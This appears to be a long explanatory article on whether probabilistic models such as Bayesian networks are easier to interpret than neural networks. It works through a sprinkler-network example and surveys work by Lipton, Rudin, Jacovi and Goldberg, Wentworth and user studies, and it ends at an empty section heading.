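# Are Bayesian models easier to understand than neural networks, and does the difference survive at millions of variables?

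## Latent variables, priors and what it means to understand a model

A probabilistic model describes how data could have arisen by listing uncertain quantities and giving the probabilities that connect them. Engineers and doctors have used such models for decades in speech recognition, medical diagnosis and technical fault-finding. An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in this chain until the outputs fit a set of examples. The chatbots and image generators of the 2020s are neural networks.

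Many researchers call probabilistic models interpretable because a person chooses the variables, names them and writes down her assumptions about them in advance. They call neural networks opaque because nobody chose or named anything inside them. Critics answer that this interpretability comes mostly from the names, and that a probabilistic model that learned millions of unnamed variables from data would be as hard to understand as any network. Others doubt that networks are opaque, and hold that researchers can take a trained network apart and find pieces they can understand. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because "latent variable", "Bayesian" and especially "interpretable" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

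### Variables, parameters and Bayes' rule

An observed variable appears in the data, such as a word in a document or a patient's temperature. A latent variable is part of the model but is not recorded in the data, so its value must be inferred. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) gives as examples the cluster to which a data point belongs and the topics behind a collection of documents. Modellers add latent variables partly because they can make a model much smaller. *An introduction to graphical models* (Murphy, 2001) gives an example in which a network with one two-valued latent variable has 45 independent parameters, while the simplest network that captures the same distribution without it has 708.

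A parameter is a number, set by training or by a human designer, that stays the same from one input to the next. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, an article's topic is a latent variable, because it can differ between articles. The probability that an article about football contains the word "goal" is a parameter, because the model uses the same value for every article. Some authors define the terms differently. Lu calls parameters "global" latent variables and uses "local" for those that belong to a single data point, and *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) uses the same two terms. The distinction still matters for understanding a model, because a person can study a parameter once, whereas a latent variable takes a new value with every input.

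Inference about unknown quantities runs on Bayes' rule. With X for the unknown and y for the data, it reads:

P(X | y) = P(y | X) × P(X) / P(y)

P(X) is the prior, the probability distribution that the model gives to the unknown before anyone has seen the data. P(y | X) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown. P(X | y) is the posterior, the distribution over the unknown given the observed data. P(y), often called the evidence, is the total probability of the data over all possible values of the unknown, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

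### The sprinkler network

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables. Each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Murphy uses a standard example, adapted from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, with four true-or-false variables. Arrows run from Cloudy to Sprinkler and Rain, and from both of those to Wet grass.

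| Variable | Given | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | (no parents) | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler | cloudy | 0.1 |
| Sprinkler | not cloudy | 0.5 |
| Rain | cloudy | 0.8 |
| Rain | not cloudy | 0.2 |
| Wet grass | sprinkler and rain | 0.99 |
| Wet grass | sprinkler only | 0.9 |
| Wet grass | rain only | 0.9 |
| Wet grass | neither | 0.0 |

The missing arrows encode assumptions too. Cloudy has no arrow to Wet grass, so clouds can affect the grass only through the sprinkler and the rain. Because of the missing arrows, the joint probability of all four variables is a product of four factors, one from each node's table: the probabilities of the sky's state, the sprinkler's state given the sky, rain or no rain given the sky, and wet or dry grass given the sprinkler and the rain. The four tables hold nine numbers in total, while an unrestricted table would need fifteen. The saving is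 small here but grows with the number of variables. With n two-valued variables, the unrestricted table grows as 2ⁿ and the factored form as n × 2ᵏ, where k is the largest number of parents that any node has.

Now suppose that someone sees wet grass and knows nothing else. Six combinations of sky, sprinkler and rain could have produced it.

| Sky | Sprinkler | Rain | Product | Joint probability with wet grass |
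|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.99 | 0.0396 |
| cloudy | on | no | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0090 |
| cloudy | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.3240 |
| clear | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| clear | on | no | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.1800 |
| clear | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0450 |

The six rows add up to 0.6471, the probability of wet grass. The four rows with the sprinkler on add up to 0.2781, so the posterior probability of the sprinkler is 0.2781 / 0.6471 = 0.430. The four rows with rain add up to 0.4581, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.4581 / 0.6471 = 0.708. The two posteriors do not sum to one because the sprinkler can be on while it rains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the sprinkler. Its prior is 0.30 and the likelihood of wet grass with the sprinkler on is 0.927, so its posterior is 0.927 × 0.30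 / 0.6471 = 0.430.

Next the observer learns that it has been raining. Only the rows with rain still count, and their probabilities total 0.4581. Cases with the sprinkler on account for 0.0891 of that. The probability that the sprinkler was on, which rose from 0.30 to 0.43 when the observer saw wet grass, therefore falls to 0.0891/0.4581, or 0.1945. Murphy's web tutorial, *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, calls this "explaining away". When two causes could each account for the same effect, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

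In this network, clouds make rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, so the two are not quite independent before someone looks at the grass, although the tutorial says they are. Part of the fall in the sprinkler's probability therefore comes from what rain implies about the sky. If the observer already knows that the sky is clear, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.836 given wet grass and 0.524 after also learning that it rained, a drop due entirely to explaining away.

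A reader can check all of this by hand, and every table entry can be put into words, such as "on a cloudy day the sprinkler runs one time in ten." The arithmetic would give the same results without the variable names. The names in this example are unusually well supported because anyone can go outside and see whether it is raining, whereas nobody can directly observe the true topic of a document.

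### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The weights are parameters, while the activations depend on the input.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network small enough to run by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. Its three hidden units use a common rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

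y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three hidden units. For the inputs 7 and 4, the hidden units take the values 3, 0 and 11, which sum to 14, so the output is 7.

The hidden units have no names, but they are variables in the ordinary sense, since each takes a value for each input, depends on earlier values and affects later ones. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat a network as a causal model with input, intermediate and output variables. An experimenter can set an intermediate variable to a chosen value to see what changes downstream, and can name the variables afterwards. In the toy network, y₁ is positive only when x₁ is the larger number, and y₂ only when x₂ is. Geiger and colleagues drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and reduce that variable to whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The simplified model follows the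 rule a person would have written, which returns x₁ if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and returns x₂ otherwise.

Researchers have no obvious rule to look for in a real network, and individual units may be the wrong parts to label. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find better parts. They are small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

However, an activation is not quite a latent variable, because the input determines it exactly and leaves no posterior to compute. *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023) shows where this difference matters. A network whose units apply the S-shaped logistic function can naturally be read as a Bayesian network with a logistic regression at each node. But when the network has several hidden layers, the values it computes for its hidden units no longer match those of the corresponding nodes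 in the Bayesian network.

Bayesian and neural networks also differ in the questions they can answer. Choi, Wang and Darwiche (2018), in *On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks*, point out that a neural network computes a function, whereas a Bayesian network is a model, and each query to it computes a different function. The same sprinkler tables can give the probability that the sprinkler was on given wet grass, or the probability of wet grass given clouds. The neural network for the larger of two numbers computes only that.

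### Three things called Bayesian

The sprinkler model is a Bayesian network, but Murphy points out that using such a network doesn't necessarily mean doing Bayesian statistics. The name comes from the use of Bayes' rule to infer the values of nodes. The table entries can be estimated by counting. For example, to estimate how often the grass gets wet when it rains and the sprinkler runs, one can divide the number of days on which all three happened by the number of days on which it rained and the sprinkler ran.

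Bayesian inference over a model's parameters is a separate decision. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts it with the frequentist view, on which parameters are fixed but unknown and learning means estimating them. On the Bayesian view, parameters are random variables with a prior, and learning means updating that prior on the data. Suppose a gardener's diary has three days with both rain and sprinkler, and the grass was wet on all three. Counting gives a probability of 1 that the grass is wet on such days. A uniform prior has the effect of adding one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day, so the estimate becomes 4/5. Bayesian inference can be applied to any model with parameters, whether or not anything in the model has a name, and it does not supply names.

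A Bayesian neural network treats the weights of a neural network in the same way. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) defines it as a network with random components that is trained by Bayesian inference, and says the main goal of the randomness is to give a better idea of the uncertainty in the results. The priors are explicit, often a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, but they don't make the network readable. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the weights "have no intuitive interpretation". *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that modellers also cannot interpret how a prior on the weights affects the family of functions the network can represent. It proposes stating the prior over functions instead.

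So only the Bayesian network has named parts by design, and only where a person put them in. Murphy describes learning procedures that add hidden nodes one at a time until the model's score drops, and nodes added this way have no names.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what they meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and relies on Lipton's categories. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues for a formal definition and concedes that most of the literature uses informal ones.

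Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He divides transparency into three kinds, depending on whether a person is supposed to understand the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and can step through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. Both the sprinkler network and the network that finds the larger of two numbers are simulatable. Any model stops being simulatable once it is large enough. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable, but Lipton thinks the human mind can hold so little that their limits would differ by only several orders of magnitude. He concludes that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very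 many inputs may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one answer, since even a huge decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf. Bayesian networks do rather badly on the work per answer. A neural network produces its answer in one pass, whereas an exact posterior generally requires a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Murphy explains how algorithms exploit the missing arrows to shorten the sum, but their running time is still exponential in the size of the largest cluster of variables they must handle together. Many large models therefore rely on approximations, and anyone who wants to follow an answer must also follow the approximation method.

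In Lipton's scheme, a model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The sprinkler tables are a clear example. Unlike simulatability, decomposability could in principle survive growth, because every table in a model with a million tables might still be readable. Lipton cautions that the inputs must themselves be meaningful, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, and that a part that looks readable may mislead on its own. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity, so one has to know what else is in the model to interpret that weight correctly.

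Algorithmic transparency is the sense whose meaning has changed most. Lipton uses it for the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but one could not prove this for deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead applies the term to the procedure by which a model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. On this later reading, a neural network with published weights would seem to qualify. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, including every weight, but that this knowledge does not bring understanding.

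People who call Bayesian models interpretable mostly seem to mean decomposability, and people who say that any model becomes uninterpretable when it is large enough mostly mean simulatability, so they can both be right. They disagree about whether the pieces of a very large learned model would still have intuitive explanations, and whether someone who understood each piece would then understand what the model does. The phrase "millions of latent variables" is also ambiguous, because it can mean millions of copies of one kind, which a reader has to understand only once, or millions of different kinds.

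### Local, faithful and plausible explanations

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local explanation covers a single output. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classes simulatability (understanding the whole model) and decomposability (understanding its modules) as two forms of global understanding. An example of a local explanation is "The sprinkler became less likely because rain was enough to account for the wet grass". A popular local explanation for image classifiers is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed.

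Local explanations are far easier to produce than global ones when a model is large, and they are often all a user wants, as when a doctor asks about one patient. But they may not apply to other inputs, even similar ones. Lipton notes that changing one pixel may produce a very different saliency map, so a map for one image is poor evidence about the next image.

Explanations also differ in whether they are true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. A second model trained on human-written justifications can produce convincing reasons for the first model's decisions, even if those reasons played no part in them. They suggest that the worst case may be giving a plausible but unfaithful explanation to a judge who is weighing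 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because the ratings measure plausibility. They argue that better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness unattainable, because any explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead.

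*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts. Under this definition, explanations must be about the model itself, describe causal mechanisms and be falsifiable.

Labels mainly affect how plausible an explanation is. "It rained, so the grass is wet" convinces because of the words, which the sprinkler model's arithmetic does not use. The explanation is also faithful in that network because a person wrote the tables to fit the names. If the model had learned its tables from data, someone would have to check whether the explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about every model claimed to be "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a component of language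 models that weights the parts of an input. Researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the models' reasoning at all. Jacovi and Goldberg want such claims to face the same tests as explanations of a black box, and their argument gives no reason to exempt a model because its nodes have names or its unknowns have priors.

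## The case that probabilistic models are easier to understand

The view that probabilistic models are easier to understand combines five claims. People choose the variables to match concepts they already have. They write their assumptions down as priors and probability tables, so others can dispute them one at a time. The knowledge in the model is separate from the algorithm that reasons with it. People can trace the effect of changing one part. The answers are probabilities, so a user can see how uncertain they are. These claims depend on different conditions, so some can be true of a model while others are false.

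### What each claim needs

Medicine is perhaps the clearest case for choosing variables by hand. Reiter, in *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, argues that if he builds a diagnosis system as a Bayesian model, he can explain to doctors and regulators exactly what it does and what data, evidence or knowledge lies behind each part. He thinks nobody can do this with a black-box neural model. His argument works when a person picked the variables and the numbers describe the things named. A clinician who fills in a table for tuberculosis knows which disease she means. But when an algorithm creates its own variables, any name someone gives them afterwards is a guess that needs checking.

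Written assumptions are easy to dispute when they concern something people know about. The Asia network, an eight-variable teaching example about lung disease, sets the probability of tuberculosis at 5% for a patient who has travelled and 1% for one who has not. A doctor who thinks 1% is too high can dispute that number without objecting to anything else in the model. She would have no such opinion about the priors on a Bayesian neural network's weights.

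Probabilistic models keep knowledge separate from inference, so people can argue about the facts without also arguing about the arithmetic. *Individuals vs. BARD*, which describes an online system for building Bayesian networks in groups, defines reasoning errors as bad ways to develop or combine beliefs, as opposed to bad beliefs. A network computes what an analyst's beliefs imply but doesn't correct them. If the inference is exact and the answer looks absurd, the analyst knows that the fault lies in something she put in. If the inference is approximate, the approximation could also be at fault.

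Reiter wants to be able to update a model as well as justify it. Suppose a model predicts which Covid patients will need intensive care, and new data arrive on how well one vaccine works against one variant in one group of people. He says he can add these data to a well-structured Bayesian system without changing the rest. He can also take some of the model's numbers from a randomised clinical trial, which doctors trust more than patterns found by a learning system, and ask experts to estimate others when data are scarce. He doesn't think Bayesian networks suit every task, and he thinks it would be stupid to use one to recognise pictures of cats.

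The sprinkler network shows how changing one number can affect the probabilities of other variables. Suppose the gardener discovers that the sprinkler runs on 30% of cloudy days instead of 10%, and changes only that number. The probability of rain before anyone looks at the grass stays at 0.5. But once someone sees wet grass, the probability that the sprinkler was on becomes 0.558 instead of 0.430, and the probability of rain becomes 0.692 instead of 0.708, although the rain table is the same. The arrows show which probabilities the change can affect, but a reader needs the tables to calculate by how much, which is easy with four variables. Correcting one number at a time also requires each number to make sense separately. If an algorithm fitted all the tables together, so that an error in one offset an error in another, correcting just one of them could make the predictions worse.

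Probabilities in the output help only if the model contains roughly the right causes. In the sprinkler network, if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the probability that the sprinkler was on is exactly 1, because the tables allow no other cause. The network would give the same wrong answer if the sprinkler had been off and heavy dew had wet the grass.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

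The best-known argument for this view concerns interpretable models in general, not Bayesian models specifically. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people who make decisions about parole or medical treatment should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black boxes that are explained afterwards. By an "explanation" she means a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the first one does. It can't match the original everywhere, because then the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

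An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may well have depended on race only through those correlations.

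Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules from data, and in Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the COMPAS surveys will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). She concedes that interpretable models take more work, because an analyst has to know the domain and finding the best short list is computationally hard. But she argues that they need not be less accurate, at least where the inputs are already meaningful.

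Rudin counts a model as interpretable if people have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what they know about the domain. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that most of applied Bayesian statistics arguably fits this definition, because its models must follow an interpretable process for generating data. However, the three rules contain no priors or latent variables. People can read them because there are only three, and Rudin cites the limit of about seven items that a person can hold in mind. She also says that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her argument therefore favours small, open models with meaningful inputs, and it supports a Bayesian network only if the network fits that description.

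Krakovna (2016), in *Building Interpretable Models*, likewise writes that the flexibility of a Bayesian network is "also its curse" when there are many features, and that its structure can be difficult to interpret. Her classifier is still Bayesian, but it arranges the features in trees and puts those unrelated to the outcome in a separate group.

### Restricting what a model can be

Supporters who expect a model to learn most of its content need another argument, because nobody will have named the parts by hand. Some base this argument on probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so define a probabilistic model. They accept that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but argue that the structure can stay readable because people designed the space of programs that the learner searches.

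In 2015, for example, Lake and colleagues published a model that represents a handwritten character as a short program. The program combines pen movements into strokes and specifies how each stroke joins the earlier ones. When the model learns an unfamiliar letter, a reader can tell what each part of its program is for, even without a name for the letter. Saad and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach to time series. Their learned programs combine pieces such as linear trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes, so a reader can inspect them to see whether a series is probably periodic.

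This works if the designers know in advance what kinds of pieces make up the domain, as they do for handwriting. It is much less clear that anyone could design such a vocabulary for a model that has to cover tyres, table manners and mathematical proofs. Supporters point out that people already maintain models too big for any one person to understand, such as game engines and epidemic simulators. This suggests that size alone need not prevent a team from understanding a model. But people wrote those models piece by piece, and a learning algorithm would have to find pieces that are just as easy to follow.

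A related argument comes from software security. Engineers who need a secure program restrict how they write it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is far harder. A programmer can easily write a program that is guaranteed to stop, but for some programs found on the internet, nobody can work out in practice whether they ever stop. She can also leave backdoors out of her own code, but would struggle to show that a stranger's compiled program has none. On this view, AI researchers should look for ways to build systems that only produce ones people can check, instead of trying to prove things about the billions of numbers in a trained model.

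The principle seems right for software. Whether it favours probabilistic models depends on what their restrictions rule out. A Bayesian network with enough arrows can represent any joint distribution over its variables, so the format itself rules out very little. A short, readable learning algorithm doesn't show that probabilistic models are easier to understand either, because neural networks have such algorithms too, and the hard part is understanding what the algorithm learns.

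A more modest argument holds even if nobody can read what the model has learned. Suppose researchers analyzed a neural network and discovered that it was running a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on an enormous Bayesian network inside it. They would count this as great progress, even if they couldn't read the Bayesian network. Anyone who builds the system as a Bayesian network has this knowledge from the start. They know that each number is a probability and that every output follows from those probabilities by a known procedure. Supporters add that a system confined to this procedure has fewer ways to carry out dangerous computation, and that people have less computation to inspect.

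The reply is that no one has yet interpreted the enormous network. It is also fairer to compare the neural network with the Bayesian network alone, without the inference algorithm. In that comparison, both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only a few others, and neither is clearly easier to understand.

I think of the sprinkler tables with the names removed as a fair test of the argument, and they come out in between.

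If the nodes were numbered instead of named, a reader wouldn't know that the model is about grass, but would still know that 0.99 is the probability that node 4 is true when nodes 2 and 3 are. That is more than the reader could learn from a weight in a neural network.

### How well people follow a Bayesian network

Reiter calls Bayesian models transparent but not intuitive, because most people struggle with complex probabilistic reasoning. Psychologists have studied this by comparing people's judgements with a Bayesian network's answers. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists three known errors. People revise their beliefs too little, they fail to explain away (to lower their belief in one cause when another accounts for the effect), and they treat facts as relevant when the network makes them irrelevant. For example, someone who knows that the sky is cloudy, and hasn't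 seen the grass, learns nothing about rain from hearing that the sprinkler is off, but people tend to think this information still counts.

People usually get reasoning about competing causes partly right. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, report that people do explain away, but less than the causal structure implies they should. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* gives a legal example in which either abuse or a disorder could have caused a child's symptom. Evidence of abuse should make the disorder less likely, but people sometimes treat it as making the disorder more likely, and they give the evidence too little weight. Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, attribute such mistakes to an associative bias they call the rich-get-richer principle.

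Causal stories do help people reason somewhat. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Krynski and Tenenbaum on the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram. When they told people that benign cysts can also produce a positive result, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 42%. This is good evidence that naming causes helps, although most participants still answered incorrectly. In later experiments by Hayes and colleagues, causal information sometimes made the errors smaller but did not guarantee a correct answer.

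Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested people on actual networks in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. They recruited participants online in the UK, gave them a tutorial, and required them to answer at least half of its questions correctly. Fifty-five people failed, ran out of time or dropped out, which left 124. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 30 to 32 people, which received written explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither.

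One test network described an invented skin condition that a beach visit or a brand of sunscreen might cause. Both the condition and a genetic mutation could make skin peel. Participants had to judge, for instance, how strongly peeling pointed to the condition if they didn't know whether the mutation was present. Nyberg and colleagues also made two versions of each network with the same names and arrows but different probability tables, so nobody could reliably get the right answers just by knowing what the words meant. In one version of the skin network, the sunscreen's direct link to the condition mattered more, and in the other its indirect link through the beach did.

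People given any of the three kinds of explanation (written, visual, or both) did better than people given only the plain network on questions about the effect of an observation, the paths that carry the effect, and the way observations interact. Having both kinds together helped more than written explanations alone on questions about paths, and more than visual explanations alone on questions about effects. So even a small network with named variables leaves people with a good deal to work out. But the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the plain network, because its users couldn't open the probability tables or enter their own evidence, both of which ordinary software allows.

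### Turning inference into a list of arguments

Nyberg and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, but *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that generates them automatically. The algorithm finds the paths from the observed variables to the variable in question, calculates how much each path changes the answer, and puts the strongest ones into words.

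Suppose someone sees wet grass in the sprinkler network and asks whether the sprinkler was on. One path runs directly from the grass to the sprinkler. The table's entries for wet grass add up to 1.89 with the sprinkler on (0.99 with rain and 0.9 without) and to 0.9 with it off, so this path multiplies the odds that the sprinkler was on by 1.89/0.9, or 2.1. (The method also divides by the same sums computed without the observation, to remove any effect of the table alone, but here those sums are equal, so the result doesn't change.) The other path goes through the rain and the sky. Wet grass makes rain more likely, rain makes cloud more likely, and the sprinkler seldom runs under cloud.

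| Path from the wet grass | Effect on the odds of the sprinkler | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the sprinkler | × 2.10 | moderately more likely |
| Through rain and cloud | × 0.81 | weakly less likely |

The wording depends on the change in the logarithm of the odds. A change above 0.1 is "weak", above 0.5 "moderate" and above 1 "strong". Before anyone sees the grass, the odds of the sprinkler are 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying these odds by both effects gives a probability of 0.421, close to the exact 0.430.

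The algorithm also tests whether it can present two paths separately, by multiplying their individual effects and comparing the product with their joint effect. Suppose that an alarm sounds only when two switches are both on, and each is on half the time. Under the method's rules, learning that one switch is on has an effect of 3 to 1 in favour of the alarm, so two separate arguments would give 9 to 1. But the alarm is certain when both switches are on, so the algorithm presents them as a single argument.

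Sevilla and colleagues compared their method with a standard inference algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries. The average error in the probabilities ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across the networks, and the rank correlation was at least 0.92. The method tends to find the right considerations but overstates their strength. Anyone can inspect the tables, but a user who reads the list of arguments is reading a simpler model with its own errors, so Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here too. One advantage of the Bayesian network is that a sceptical user can check each intermediate step against the network's own probability for that variable.

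The method also scales poorly. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the number of paths. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the algorithm for networks of around 20 variables, and *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021), which presents an earlier version, leaves networks of more than 100 variables to future work. QMR-DT, a medical network that links hundreds of diseases to thousands of findings, is far larger.

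Sevilla and colleagues tested whether the arguments help by showing the Asia network to 25 people who worked in computer science and engineering. They excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. The rest rated, on a five-point scale, whether each explanation helped them understand the change in probability. The lists of arguments scored 4.1, a plain statement of the change scored 3.24, and an older method that sorts the evidence into supporting and non-supporting scored 3.15. When asked which explanation had helped most, participants chose the arguments 27 times, the plain statement 9 times and the older method 5 times.

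An earlier survey found less support for explanations. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide case and four ways of explaining it. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight. Thirteen could draw no conclusion from one of the explanations, a table with three levels of detail. Both studies recorded what people thought they understood, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such ratings measure how convincing an explanation is.

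In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín tested the lists of arguments on 124 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks. After an introduction, about 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow, but only 65% could pick out an example of a node. Others chose an arrow, or the probability that a patient has cancer. The introduction left out competing causes because the researchers thought them too difficult for the general public.

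The participants then saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most said the explanation helped them understand the prediction and made them trust it more. This is weaker evidence than it seems because everyone saw the two versions in the same order, there was no separate control group, and the 88 people in the final analysis had all scored at least four out of five on the opening quiz.

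Their written comments are more informative. Some asked why the network started from "no damage" as the most likely result of an accident, when a little damage seems almost inevitable. Others asked where the probabilities and cost figures came from. With little or no training, these people had found an assumption they could dispute, as supporters of explicit priors would hope. But the network contained only the numbers. To answer them, its builders would also have needed to record the evidence behind each number, as Reiter proposes to do for doctors and regulators.

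## The case that any model of the same size is equally hard to read

The people who questioned the car-accident network could do so because they understood the names of its nodes. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that such names account for most of the apparent readability of probabilistic models, and that without them these models pose the same problem as neural networks. This argument applies even to a network of five nodes. Others think size is also a problem, because a model with as much knowledge as a modern language model would have too many parts for anyone to read, whatever its format. That problem would remain even if every node had a correct name.

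### Removing the names

Wentworth starts with a version of the sprinkler network in the style of Judea Pearl, who pioneered Bayesian networks. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. These names make the network look easy to understand, but its calculations don't use them. The same graph and code could describe sleep. The season would affect bedroom temperature and exercise, these would affect sleep quality, and sleep quality would affect the next day's work. If someone replaced every name with a random string, the model would compute the same results, but a reader would no longer know what it was about.

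Wentworth accepts that a causal model isn't supposed to connect its variables to the world, but he thinks interpretability is about making that connection. Researchers studying a neural network would count finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees as a success, because they would then know what the neuron stands for. The equivalent task for a probabilistic model is to take a node, ignore its name, and work out what it stands for. Wentworth says people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. A modeller who names a node "tree" still has to check that it tracks trees, and the name doesn't help her check. Wentworth even sees the lack of names in neural networks as an advantage, because names can make people think they understand a variable when they don't.

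The four-node sprinkler network shows when deleted names can be recovered. Suppose the nodes have lost their names, but a gardener's diary records clouds, rain, sprinkler use and wet grass for many days. The four names can be assigned in 24 ways. The sprinkler runs on 30% of days and the grass is wet on 65%, so those two nodes can be identified by how often they are true. Clouds and rain each occur on half of all days, but they can be told apart because the grass is wet on 92% of rainy days and only 75% of cloudy ones. The diary is therefore enough to recover every name. It would not be enough for a latent variable invented by an algorithm, because the diary has no column for that variable and nobody has a list of names that must include the right one. Language models can suggest names, and researchers have used them to restore readable names to scrambled computer code, but the suggestions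 still need checking.

Wentworth's argument is therefore much stronger for latent variables than for observed ones. In a working garden system, "sprinkler" might be read from a sensor on the valve and "season" from a calendar. These names record how someone measured the variables, so deleting them removes information about how the model relates to the world. But this doesn't favour probabilistic models, since a neural network's inputs and outputs usually have such names too.

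Some critics reject Wentworth's definition of interpretability because people can learn a lot about how a model works without knowing what its variables stand for. An engineer might recognise that a stretch of unnamed code computes a Fourier transform, a standard way to split a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a library function. Similarly, anyone who reads a handwritten program that detects trees by looking for green pixels can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter, so in one sense the program is easy to interpret. On Wentworth's definition it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because its output doesn't reliably track trees. Both descriptions are reasonable, because one user may want to predict the program's failures and another may need the label "tree" to be accurate.

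The comparison also mixes the type of model with how it was made. The probabilistic models that people call readable are usually written by hand, while the unreadable networks are trained. The small network that returns the larger of two numbers is readable because its weights follow a simple rule. Wentworth's defenders reply that a fair comparison must use two learned models, because nobody can write by hand a model that does what large trained networks do.

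### Reading a neural network as a Bayesian network

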